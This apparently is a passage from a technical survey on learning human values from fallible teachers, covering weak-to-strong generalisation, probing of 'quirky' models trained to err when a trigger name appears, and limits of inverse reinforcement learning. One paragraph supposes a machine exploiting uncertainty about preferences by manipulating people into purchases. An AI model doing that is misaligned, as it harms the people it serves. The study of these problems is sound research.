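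Burns and colleagues acknowledge that a human teacher's errors could be much easier for a large model to copy than a small model's errors. The large model may have no existing way to represent a small model's odd mistakes, whereas people's opinions and mistakes fill the text that language models learn from. That text also contains plenty of correct human answers, which may have made the students' task artificially easy. An experiment with images partly addresses this second concern. The students had never trained on the image categories, yet the better one reached 64.2% accuracy. Its supervisor's accuracy was 56.6% and the ceiling was 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 0.42.

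In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students agreed with fewer of their supervisors' errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) found the opposite in image classifiers trained on ordinary human-made datasets, where larger networks reproduced the systematic label errors more faithfully. On one well-known set of photographs, a smaller network would outperform a larger one on corrected labels if mislabelled images became 5% more prevalent. The results may differ because Burns and colleagues briefly adjusted models that already knew a lot, whereas a network that learns mainly from the labels has less prior knowledge to counter their errors.

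EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using one with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The attempted remedies, including retraining on the student's own labels and discarding suspicious labels, mostly failed. The confidence term did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit at roughly this scale.

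### Which errors a student can inherit

Research in 2025 and 2026 has focused on why students outperform their supervisors, and it makes the second premise more precise. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and end up at 75%. It explores the explanation that the two know different things. The researchers compared the mistakes that 12 pairs of models made on 15 of the language tasks before training, and found that both complementary knowledge and accuracy mattered for the gains.

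*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes mathematically which of a teacher's errors the student learns. Roughly, the harmful ones arise from features that the teacher represents poorly and the student represents prominently. A measure of this overlap correlated strongly with students' performance across various settings. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves in simple models that a student can also outperform its teacher because stronger regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions) stops it from fitting the teacher's noise. In another of the paper's models, the student learns easy features from the teacher and gets the hard ones from its own earlier training.

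In these explanations, the student has some advantage over the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) removes the usual advantages by giving both models the same set of possible solutions and training the student until it fits the teacher's labels completely. It studies the number of teacher-labelled examples as a separate influence on the result.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concludes that the choice between supervisors should depend on which errors a particular student can inherit, so the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another. Neither the supervisors' accuracy nor the overlap between their errors determines which errors a student can inherit.

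In the ward example, the learner that missed every quiet patient in pain could tell quiet patients from expressive ones. Suppose another learner measures only heart rate and blood chemistry, which reliably show whether a patient is in pain but not whether the patient is quiet. This learner treats all 500 patients in pain alike. Teacher B ticked the box for 420 of them, or 84%, so the learner follows the majority and gets every patient right. It does better than the first learner because it cannot detect quietness, the feature on which the teacher's mistake depends.

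This is unreliable with a large language model, which can probably recognise almost any feature that sways a human rater. But it does mean that the third premise does not always hold. Whether training favours the teacher's errors depends on how easily the learner can represent them, what it had already learned and how long it trains. These studies do not settle whether training on people's ratings of behaviour favours the raters' errors. Most of them use small models or mathematical stand-ins as supervisors, and the least encouraging of the original results came from real preference data.

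### Models that err on cue

A learner that gives the teacher's wrong answer may still represent the right one internally. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the model accepts a sum as true for "Bob" if its first digit is one too high. They produced 96 such models from eight language models and 12 datasets.

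The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. They trained each probe only on easy questions with Alice's name, where its answers could be checked against correct labels, and tested it on hard questions with Bob's name. A probe that had learned to detect the model's upcoming output would give Bob's answers, while one that had learned to detect the correct answer represented inside the model would give Alice's.

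The probe mostly gave Alice's answers. The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On Bob's hard questions, the best method scored 0.79. A probe that followed Bob's errors scored 0.53 and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the gap between them. Without the jump from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%. Probes in the middle layers of a network usually tracked the truth, while those near the output sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output instead. The researchers could also detect unusual behaviour without any examples from Bob, by flagging internal activity unlike that on Alice's easy questions. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reproduced the probing experiments on recurrent networks, which process text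 differently.

This is direct evidence for Wentworth's distinction between having a concept and acting on it. It is weaker evidence that a learner with a mistaken teacher will have the right concept, because Mallen and colleagues also taught their models the correct answers, and every quirky model had to learn the truth to answer as Alice. Nothing on Teacher B's charts would train a learner to identify which quiet patients are in pain, so it would have to learn that elsewhere. The probes were also somewhat fragile. When the researchers varied the wording of the questions for one model, the probes recovered an average of 41% of the gap, down from 63%.

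A hospital could try the same approach by training a probe on patients whose condition it had verified and applying it to quiet patients. The hospital would still have to test some quiet patients independently to find out whether the probe was detecting pain or the nurse's opinion of it. EleutherAI likewise concludes that even when a strong student generalises as hoped, someone has to confirm it with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Medicine may supply such a signal for pain, but it is much harder to say what could be used to check the nurse's belief that the more grateful patient should have the last dose.

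## Why behaviour alone does not separate values from mistakes

A learner could ignore the charts and watch which patients the nurse gives painkillers to. Suppose the nurse treats every patient in pain who groans and almost none who stay quiet. The nurse may be inattentive, caring equally about all patients but not noticing the quiet ones' pain, or callous, noticing it but caring less about people who don't complain. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but a machine that served the inattentive nurse's values would treat the quiet patients, and one that served the callous nurse's values would not.

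One more observation seems to be enough to tell an inattentive nurse from a callous one. If a doctor tests a quiet patient and tells the nurse that the patient is in pain, the inattentive nurse gives the drug and the callous one does not. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) builds this comparison into reward learning for robots. People demonstrate a task without guidance, then again after someone has directed their attention to features they seemed to neglect. The model uses the same reward function for both sets of demonstrations but gives each feature its own rationality level, which can differ between the two sets. If people respect a feature only after someone points it out, they had probably overlooked it.

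The comparison depends on the assumption that pointing something out changes what people notice but not what they want. A callous nurse might give the drug only because a doctor is watching, and an inattentive nurse might withhold it out of distrust for the test. The doctor could leave the room or explain the test better, but would then need new assumptions about how the nurse behaves alone or what the nurse finds convincing. Such assumptions would be necessary even if we could observe the nurse in every possible situation.

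### What a rational person's behaviour leaves open

Some ambiguity remains even if the nurse has no biases. Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices have studied it for decades, using nearly the same mathematics as IRL, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Take a Boltzmann-rational nurse with $\beta = 1$ who expects to go on choosing in the same way. The Boltzmann formula then implies

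$$\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a' \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

Behaviour therefore reveals only differences between action-values in the same state, which do not determine the rewards behind them. Let *h* be any function that gives each state a number, let $p(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to *s′*, and let $\gamma$ be the factor by which the nurse discounts the future. The reward function

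$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

produces the same behaviour as *r*. The extra terms pay the nurse for arriving in a state and take the payment back when the nurse leaves, so they never change which action is better. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data from the same environment cannot remove this ambiguity.

One function in this family is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. If the nurse withholds the drug from nine in ten quiet patients in pain, this function gives about −0.1 for withholding and −2.3 for treating. It fits any behaviour perfectly but contains only the nurse's habits.

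The remedy in this case is to watch the nurse on another ward where the same actions have different effects, because reward functions that predict the same behaviour on this ward can predict different behaviour there. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant, which has no effect on choices. But the proof assumes we already know how the person gets from rewards to actions.

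### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function *R*, and a planner *p* that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. In their set-up, the observer knows the person's complete policy $\pi$, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. A pair is compatible with the policy if

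$$p(R) = \pi.$$

They prove that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair by letting *p* be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. So even observing all of the nurse's behaviour would not rule out any reward function.

Some compatible pairs are easy to write down:

- The planner ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$, and the reward function is zero everywhere. On this account the nurse wants nothing and follows a routine.
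- The planner is greedy, meaning that it takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function $R_\pi(s,a)$ is 1 if *a* is what the nurse does in state *s*, and 0 otherwise. The nurse wants to do whatever the nurse does, and always succeeds.
- The planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward function is $-R_\pi$. The nurse hates every one of these actions and unfailingly picks the worst.

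The same reversal works on any explanation, including the true one. For a planner *p*, let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives $p(R)$, which is $\pi$ again. If the nurse is inattentive and wants to relieve pain, the behaviour fits equally well with a nurse who wants patients to suffer and is bad at making them suffer.

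The table shows the rewards each explanation would imply for two patients in pain. Each cell gives the reward for treating the patient, then the reward for withholding the drug.

| Explanation of the nurse | Groaning patient | Quiet patient | What a machine would do to maximise this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to relieve pain, overlooks quiet patients | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Treat both |
| Wants nothing, follows a routine | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
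| Wants to do whatever the nurse does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Treat only the groaning patient |
| Hates whatever the nurse does | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Treat only the quiet patient |
| Wants suffering, plans backwards | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Treat neither |

All five nurses behave identically, and between them they recommend everything that a machine could do.

The machine cannot find a cautious compromise either. Suppose it does not know whether the true reward function is *R* or $-R$. For any policy, the shortfall from the best possible result under *R* plus the shortfall under $-R$ equals the difference between the best and worst possible results. At least one of the two shortfalls is therefore half that difference or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals.

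The ambiguity becomes more dangerous if the machine can influence the person. A system that shows people manipulative adverts might infer from their purchases that they wanted the product, but the purchases also fit the explanation that the adverts disrupted their planning and left their values unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine could have an incentive to exploit this doubt. Even if it assigns a very low probability to people wanting what the adverts make them buy, it may gain by making them buy it if that supposed want is easy enough to satisfy.

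### Why simpler explanations do not settle it

When many explanations fit the same behaviour, people usually prefer the simple ones, and the explanation that a nurse hates everything the nurse does seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length *K* of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Their proof starts from any compatible pair $(p,R)$, which could be the true one.

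1. Take the shortest program that outputs *p* and *R*, and add an instruction to apply *p* to *R*. The program now outputs the policy $\pi$.
2. Add a few more instructions to turn $\pi$ into one of the odd pairs. For instance, "ignore the input and output $\pi$" defines a planner, and the reward function that goes with it is zero.
3. The added instructions are short and do not depend on how complicated the nurse is. Calling their length *c*, and writing $p_\pi$ for the planner that always outputs $\pi$, we get

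$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p,R) + c.$$

This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest, so the pair with the routine-following nurse is at most *c* more complex than the simplest one. The same argument applies to the other two odd pairs. Reversing a pair also takes only a few instructions, so every explanation has a counterpart of nearly equal complexity with the opposite reward function.

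Armstrong and Mindermann also considered changing the measure. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, at least for the routine-following pair. Requiring only a simple reward function favours the reward that is zero everywhere, and requiring only a simple planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three odd pairs but allow mixtures, such as one in which the nurse follows a routine on weekdays and at weekends wants to do whatever the nurse does.

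The length of *c* depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the program for the true pair is the single character "0" and the program for every other pair is millions of characters long. The theorem therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations above are short, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

A more important gap is that the theorem does not show the true explanation to be more complex than the odd ones. If the true explanation were the simplest by ten bits, a learner that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit would assign it about a thousand times the probability of its nearest rival. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that the true explanation is not close to the simplest. An explanation that matches human judgement has to specify, for example, how far the last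 digits of people's social security numbers distort what they will pay for wine, and why the distortion is greater for chocolate. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and with their own earlier opinions, and centuries of effort have not produced a simple rule for separating values from errors.

These arguments show that the true pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, so the pair's complexity matters only if some other way of generating that behaviour is shorter. The arguments would also seem to count against relying on simplicity in physics, since one could "explain" the history of the universe by an empty starting state and a law that lists every event. Physicists still rely on simplicity, but they have good reason to think that compact laws produce the events they observe. It is much less clear that any part of a brain is a reward function and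 the rest is its planner. If the shortest program for the nurse's behaviour describes neurons, then any division into wants and mistakes is our addition.

The result about reversed pairs does not depend on the conjecture. The explanation that a nurse wants to relieve pain differs by only a few bits from the explanation that the nurse wants suffering and plans backwards. No observation can increase that difference, because both explanations fit everything the nurse could ever do.

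### Christiano's argument from unlimited data

Christiano had reached a similar conclusion less formally in 2015. He imagined an "easy" version of the problem, in which we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought this was still far from solved.

Christiano's reason is that accuracy, the usual standard for a model, gives no guidance here. A machine that followed a perfectly accurate model of the nurse would do only as well as the nurse, just as a cloned policy would. To do better, it has to know which parts of the nurse's behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore writes that the model of the person's errors "isn't an afterthought", since it also determines what counts as success. He doubts that such a model would be easier to write than a complete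 model of human behaviour. The likeliest principled answer to what the brain is really optimising is reproductive success, which is not what the machine is meant to learn from the nurse.

Christiano made an exception for narrow tasks such as driving, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He did not expect the same to be true of designing a city or running a company. He also suspected that progress in cognitive science might show that the question is badly defined.

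People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong compares our judgements about preferences with Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. But we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, so an attribution that predicts their behaviour perfectly can still be useless for that purpose.

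### Assuming that people are nearly rational

The most common normative assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This rules out the explanation that the nurse always picks the worst action, but not the explanation that the nurse wants to do whatever the nurse does, because that nurse would be perfectly rational. If anything, the assumption favours this second explanation over the true one, that the nurse makes mistakes. Ruling it out also requires some restriction on what people can want, such as that the reward depends on patients' pain and not on whether they groan.

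Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make the assumption explicit. For each demonstrator *k*, someone declares an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that person falls short of the best possible behaviour. A reward function *r* is feasible if, for every demonstrator,

$$\max_{d}\; r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k,$$

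where $d_k$ records how often the person takes each action in each state (counting later times for less), and the maximum runs over all possible records. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of feasible reward functions. Suppose one nurse neglects quiet patients, while another treats them but neglects patients who are confused. A tight limit for the second nurse excludes reward functions on which treating quiet patients is a costly mistake. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrators who complement each other in this way, one can recover reward functions that favour the best policy although nobody in the data comes close to following it.

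The guarantee holds only if the declared limits allow the true reward function. On the ward, it is hard to see how anyone could set a limit without already judging how much the nurse's omissions matter. A reward function that scores every action equally also satisfies every limit, so Kim and colleagues need further criteria to exclude it.

One could assume instead that people learn, so that their mistakes become negligible over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies "no-regret" learners, whose average loss compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In general, their behaviour shows only which action they prefer in each state, not how strongly they prefer it. For example, it would not show whether leaving a patient in pain is slightly worse than treating them or far worse, and a machine would need that information to allocate scarce painkillers.

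Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities. This makes preferences much easier to estimate, but it is the wrong assumption for the inattentive nurse, because it leaves only the nurse's preferences to explain why quiet patients go untreated. Another common approach is to fix the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction that set the reward for stopping reading to zero. They point out that if the fixed value is wrong, the other estimates can be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

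### Learning the planner from known rewards

Sometimes we know what people want. Professional tennis players want to win, and Rawat and Rust cite work that therefore fixes the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing, then uses players' serves to infer their *beliefs* about which serves work. A hospital could similarly run an exercise in which the nurse's only task is to find as many patients in pain as possible, and check the answers with an independent test. If the nurse tries hard and still misses most of the quiet patients in pain, inattention becomes the better explanation of what happens on the ward. This also assumes that the nurse judges patients the same way during the exercise as on an ordinary evening.

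Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this approach and the assumption of near-rationality. Their simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids on which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and any move could slip sideways. One demonstrator was optimal and five were biased. Of the biased demonstrators, one saw only nearby rewards, one overestimated the chance that its moves would go as planned, and one underestimated it. The other two overvalued immediate rewards. One of them gave in to small rewards on its way to larger ones, and the other foresaw the temptation and took a detour. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all.

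The researchers represented the planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. They could adjust the network, the rewards or both until the output matched the 8,000 demonstrations. One method was given the rewards for 7,000 demonstrations, learned the planner from them, and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. Another was given no rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The researchers scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and measuring the true reward earned as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages their results over the six demonstrators without noise and the six with it.

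| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes an optimal demonstrator | 96% | 48% | 72% |
| Network that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Joint learning from a near-rational start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
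| Joint learning without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The bottom row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. For the optimal demonstrator, joint learning without the near-rational start predicted 72.4% of moves on grids with new walls, compared with 63.6% with the start. But the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% with the start. It earned the same 2.6% for every demonstrator, which suggests that the inferred rewards were almost unrelated to what the demonstrators wanted. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of the optimal demonstrator's moves but earned 98.1% of the maximum. Several moves are often equally good, so a system can infer the goal correctly without being able to predict which route someone will take.

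Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning a planner was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planner. For the optimal demonstrator, the learned planners earned about 87% and the exact planner earned 98.1%. (The paper's text gives 86.2% for joint learning, but its table lists that figure under a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards.) Their conclusion seems too pessimistic about noisy demonstrators, for whom the exact planner earned only 48%. They don't report results for an exact planner designed for noise, which would have been the fairest comparison.

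The experiment involved no people, and we can learn less about systematic errors from it than its design suggests. Without noise, a network that assumed optimality did as well as the networks that learned the planner, although five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because a biased demonstrator usually reached the best square in the end, and knowing that square is enough to do well. Learning the planner helped most clearly with the two noisy demonstrators that overvalued immediate rewards, where learning it from known rewards earned about 99%, against 76% for assuming Boltzmann rationality. The ward is a harder case than most of these grids because the nurse never ends up treating the quiet patients.

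In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do without the planner. They train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. It came close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, and on simulated robotics tasks it inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however bad those were. With enough data, the method approaches the best possible inference without anyone having to describe the demonstrators' biases. But the people it is used on must behave like those in the training examples. A network trained only on inattentive nurses would presumably mistake a callous nurse for an inattentive one. Nobody has a list of correct rewards to train on for the values people most want machines to learn, such as fairness between patients.

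### What people say about their mistakes

What people say is also evidence about their values, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers speech too, because speaking is an action and the complete policy includes everything the nurse would say. If the nurse says "I should have given her something, I had no idea she was in pain", the obvious conclusion is that the nurse is inattentive rather than callous. But a nurse who has no wants and only follows a routine would say the same sentence as part of the routine.

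People's reports of their mistakes can help separate values from mistakes if we assume the reports are usually true. This is a modest normative assumption, but it rules out some explanations of a nurse's behaviour. A nurse who wants nothing, or who wants to do whatever the nurse does, would never make a mistake, and a nurse who hates every action taken would make only mistakes. If the nurse truthfully regrets one decision and stands by another, all three explanations are false. Subtler explanations can survive, since someone could construct a reward function that fits the nurse's reports so far but is absurd everywhere else. Each further report excludes only the explanations that contradict it.

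Such reports are also fallible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people overlook their own biases, and that the order of questions can affect how they assess their own values. In one experiment on choices between gambles, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for the other answer. The callous nurse might express regret to avoid blame. A nurse who never learns that a quiet patient was in pain has nothing to report, so someone still has to run the test.

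*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) suggests using the connections between a person's values to infer ones that a system has never observed. These connections exist because people want many things for the sake of other things they want. If the nurse wants patients to sleep and recover, and pain prevents both, the nurse also has reason to want quiet patients treated for pain. Such a system could ask people fewer questions, but it has to start from values that someone has already identified correctly.

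We could also examine how the person reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a full house that only one hand can beat. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the winning hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same move. If we could read Alice's reasoning as a program, we could check whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's confidence, and whether it calls when that chance is high or low. But we would have to know that the part labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and the theories of meaning discussed earlier have not explained what makes it represent that.

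All of these methods assume that the person has a preference. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), some choices are hard because the person has no preference between the options, and their choice then cannot reveal their values. For example, a nurse who gives the last dose to the more grateful of two patients may have judged that gratitude matters, or may have found neither patient's claim stronger but had to give the dose to someone.

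## Inferring values by modelling the teacher's false beliefs and biases

Behaviour alone does not separate values from mistakes, so anyone who wants to learn from a fallible teacher has to assume something about how the teacher goes wrong. The usual way is to build the assumptions into a model of how a reward function *R*, the person's beliefs *b* and the person's biases *c* jointly produce behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination once we have watched the person act:

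$$P(R,b,c \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid R,b,c)\; P(R,b,c).$$

The last factor is the prior, meaning how probable the combination seemed beforehand.

Suppose a machine assigns a prior of one half to each hypothesis, the inattentive nurse and the callous one, and both nurses follow the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$. The inattentive nurse values relieving pain at 3 and giving a needless dose at −3, but thinks a silent patient has only a 13% chance of being in pain. Giving the drug then has an expected value of $0.13 \times 3 - 0.87 \times 3$, or about −2.2, so the nurse gives it 10% of the time. The callous nurse knows the patient is in pain but values treating a quiet patient at 2.2 less than not treating them, which also leads to treatment 10% of the time. Because the two nurses behave the same way, the odds between the hypotheses stay even however many ordinary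 evenings the machine watches.

Now a doctor tests a quiet patient and reports that the patient is in pain. The inattentive nurse becomes certain of the pain, so giving the drug is worth 3 and happens 95% of the time. The callous nurse has learned nothing new and still gives it 10% of the time. If the nurse gives the drug, the odds of inattention become 0.95 to 0.10, a probability of about 90%. If the nurse gives it after two such reports and withholds it after a third, the odds are

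$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.10}\right)^2 \times \frac{0.05}{0.90} \approx 5 \text{ to } 1.$$

The result depends on which hypotheses are on the list. Suppose we add a callous nurse who also treats 95% of patients after a report, but does so to impress the doctor, and give all three hypotheses a prior of one third. After one report and one treated patient, the probability of inattention is just under half, and further reports would never distinguish this nurse from the inattentive one. The designer's normative assumptions enter through the choice of hypotheses and priors.

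Cognitive scientists use the same calculation to model how people infer what others are thinking. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) simulates an observer that gives a weight to every combination of a goal and a starting state, then multiplies that weight by the probability of each action it sees, given that combination. The general formula covers the beliefs of the person being watched, but the paper simplifies it by assuming that this person knows the environment perfectly, so only the observer is uncertain. That assumption would not work on the ward, where the observer has to infer what the nurse failed to notice.

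### Temptation and ignorance among restaurants

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied the recipe to people who hold false beliefs and give in to temptation. They describe a person by five quantities:

- a utility function *U*, which plays the part of the reward function;
- a probability distribution $p(s)$ over the states the world might be in;
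- a number *k* for how steeply the person discounts the future;
- a number $\alpha$ for how reliably the person picks the better option (the $\beta$ of the Boltzmann formula);
- a type *Y*, which says whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether they foresee the consequences.

The discounting is hyperbolic, so an outcome *d* steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. With $k = 1$ per day, a person prefers \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow, because the \$110 is discounted to \$55. But \$110 in 31 days is discounted to \$3.44 and \$100 in 30 days to \$3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the \$100 when day 30 arrives.

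A *naive* planner does not predict this change of mind and expects to keep weighing the options as it does now, while a *sophisticated* planner predicts the change correctly. The formulas differ only in the delay that each planner uses when predicting its own later choices. The naive planner keeps counting from the present moment, while the sophisticated one resets the count to zero for every future decision.

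The researchers use the example of a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes the farther donut branch and she eats there instead. If she had wanted a donut all along, she should have gone to the nearer branch, so her walk makes little sense for a rational planner with either preference, though it does for a naive one. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop.

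A single walk like Alice's gives some information about how much she values each place. Suppose that $k = 1$ per step, a donut is worth 10, and the café is worth *V*. The nearer branch of the donut shop is four steps from her start, and the café's benefits arrive after eight steps, the last three of them beyond the branch where she gives in. She sets out for the café only if $V/9 > 10/5$, and gives in at the door of the donut shop only if $V/4 < 10$. If she is naive and rarely acts at random, *V* lies between 18 and 40. Evans and colleagues' program infers the same pattern, in which the café must be worth more to Alice than the donuts, but not so much more that she could have resisted them.

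Beth's detour is harder to interpret if we don't know what she knows. The noodle shop on her route is closed, so perhaps she wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the café. The program considers both this explanation and temptation. It raises its estimate of how much Beth likes noodles only in the scenarios where she believes the shop is open, since otherwise her walk is not evidence of how much she likes them.

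In the most interesting case, a person eats donuts in two episodes and visits the café in a third. A model without temptation infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The full model assigns a 59% probability to the person preferring the café.

Evans and colleagues checked whether such inferences are sensible by asking people to make them too. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two walks. Other participants, who knew neither thing, wrote their own explanations. For both walks, the program and these participants agreed on the three leading explanations, with false beliefs and plain preferences ranked ahead of temptation. Of 50 people asked about the three episodes, 54% thought the walker preferred the café.

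That last figure is close to the program's 59%, but the reported margin of 7 points includes an even split, so it is weak support. It does suggest that many people don't simply count visits. Agreement with human observers is also a limited standard, because the observers and the program could both be wrong about the walker in the same way. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

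The method requires the designer to know which biases people might have, the formula for each, and a plausible range for every number in it. If Beth took the long way round to avoid a former colleague behind the donut counter, the program would have to attribute this to temptation, ignorance, taste or chance. Researchers are still adding formulas. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models a person's foresight as varying with their state, which would fit a nurse who plans ahead on a calm evening but not during an emergency.

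### Teachers who misjudge what their actions do

A teacher can also be wrong about what an action leads to, unlike the inattentive nurse, who is wrong about the patient's state. For example, a nurse who thinks that one dose of a painkiller causes addiction may withhold the drug from patients who are plainly in agony. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) address this kind of error by assuming that people act nearly optimally given their own beliefs about how the world works, and trying to infer those beliefs.

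Let $T(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the person gives to reaching state *s′* by taking action *a* in state *s*. The person chooses by the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, and the action-values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a).$$

Ordinary IRL sets *T* to the real transition probabilities and solves for *R*. Reddy and colleagues first estimate *T* by having the person perform training tasks with known rewards and looking for the *T* that makes the person's actions most probable. They then hold *T* fixed and infer the rewards in new tasks.

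Training on one task is not enough to infer what a player believes about the controls. If a player always tries to land a spacecraft in the same place, we can explain every button press by supposing that the player thinks all buttons lead there. Tasks with different goals rule this out, because one set of beliefs has to fit them all. The researchers also tried restricting the possible beliefs, so that a player could think a button has the effect of a different button, but not an effect that no button has.

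In a simulated grid world, ordinary IRL failed to learn the rewards of a demonstrator who badly misunderstood the controls, while the two-stage method recovered them accurately. A third method estimated the rewards and the beliefs together, without any tasks with known rewards. It did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

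Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a falling craft with three engines. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their play was best explained by assuming they expected the game's physics to run slower than it did. The researchers used this to build an assistant that worked out where a player expected a button press to take the craft, then fired whichever engine would actually take it there. With the assistant, players landed more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

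This shows that the estimated beliefs were useful, but it doesn't show that people held them. Someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly would also play as though it ran at a lower speed. Reddy and colleagues mention the related possibility that people know the real physics but use a simpler version because they lack the time to plan with the real one. The difference hardly matters for steering a lander, but it would matter to a hospital deciding whether to teach the nurse about addiction or assign a second person to help.

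The method also requires knowing the rewards in the training tasks and how the world really responds, and it assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same throughout. The models of belief were small, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* relaxes the requirement of fixed behaviour by studying, among others, people whose choices only gradually approach the Boltzmann formula. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers the rewards of several interacting agents from recordings, does not need tasks with known rewards. It uses the observed behaviour to estimate what each agent expects, then infers rewards with those estimates held fixed, so a mistake about an agent's expectations carries over into its inferred rewards. Its developers leave inferring the two jointly to future work.

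### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

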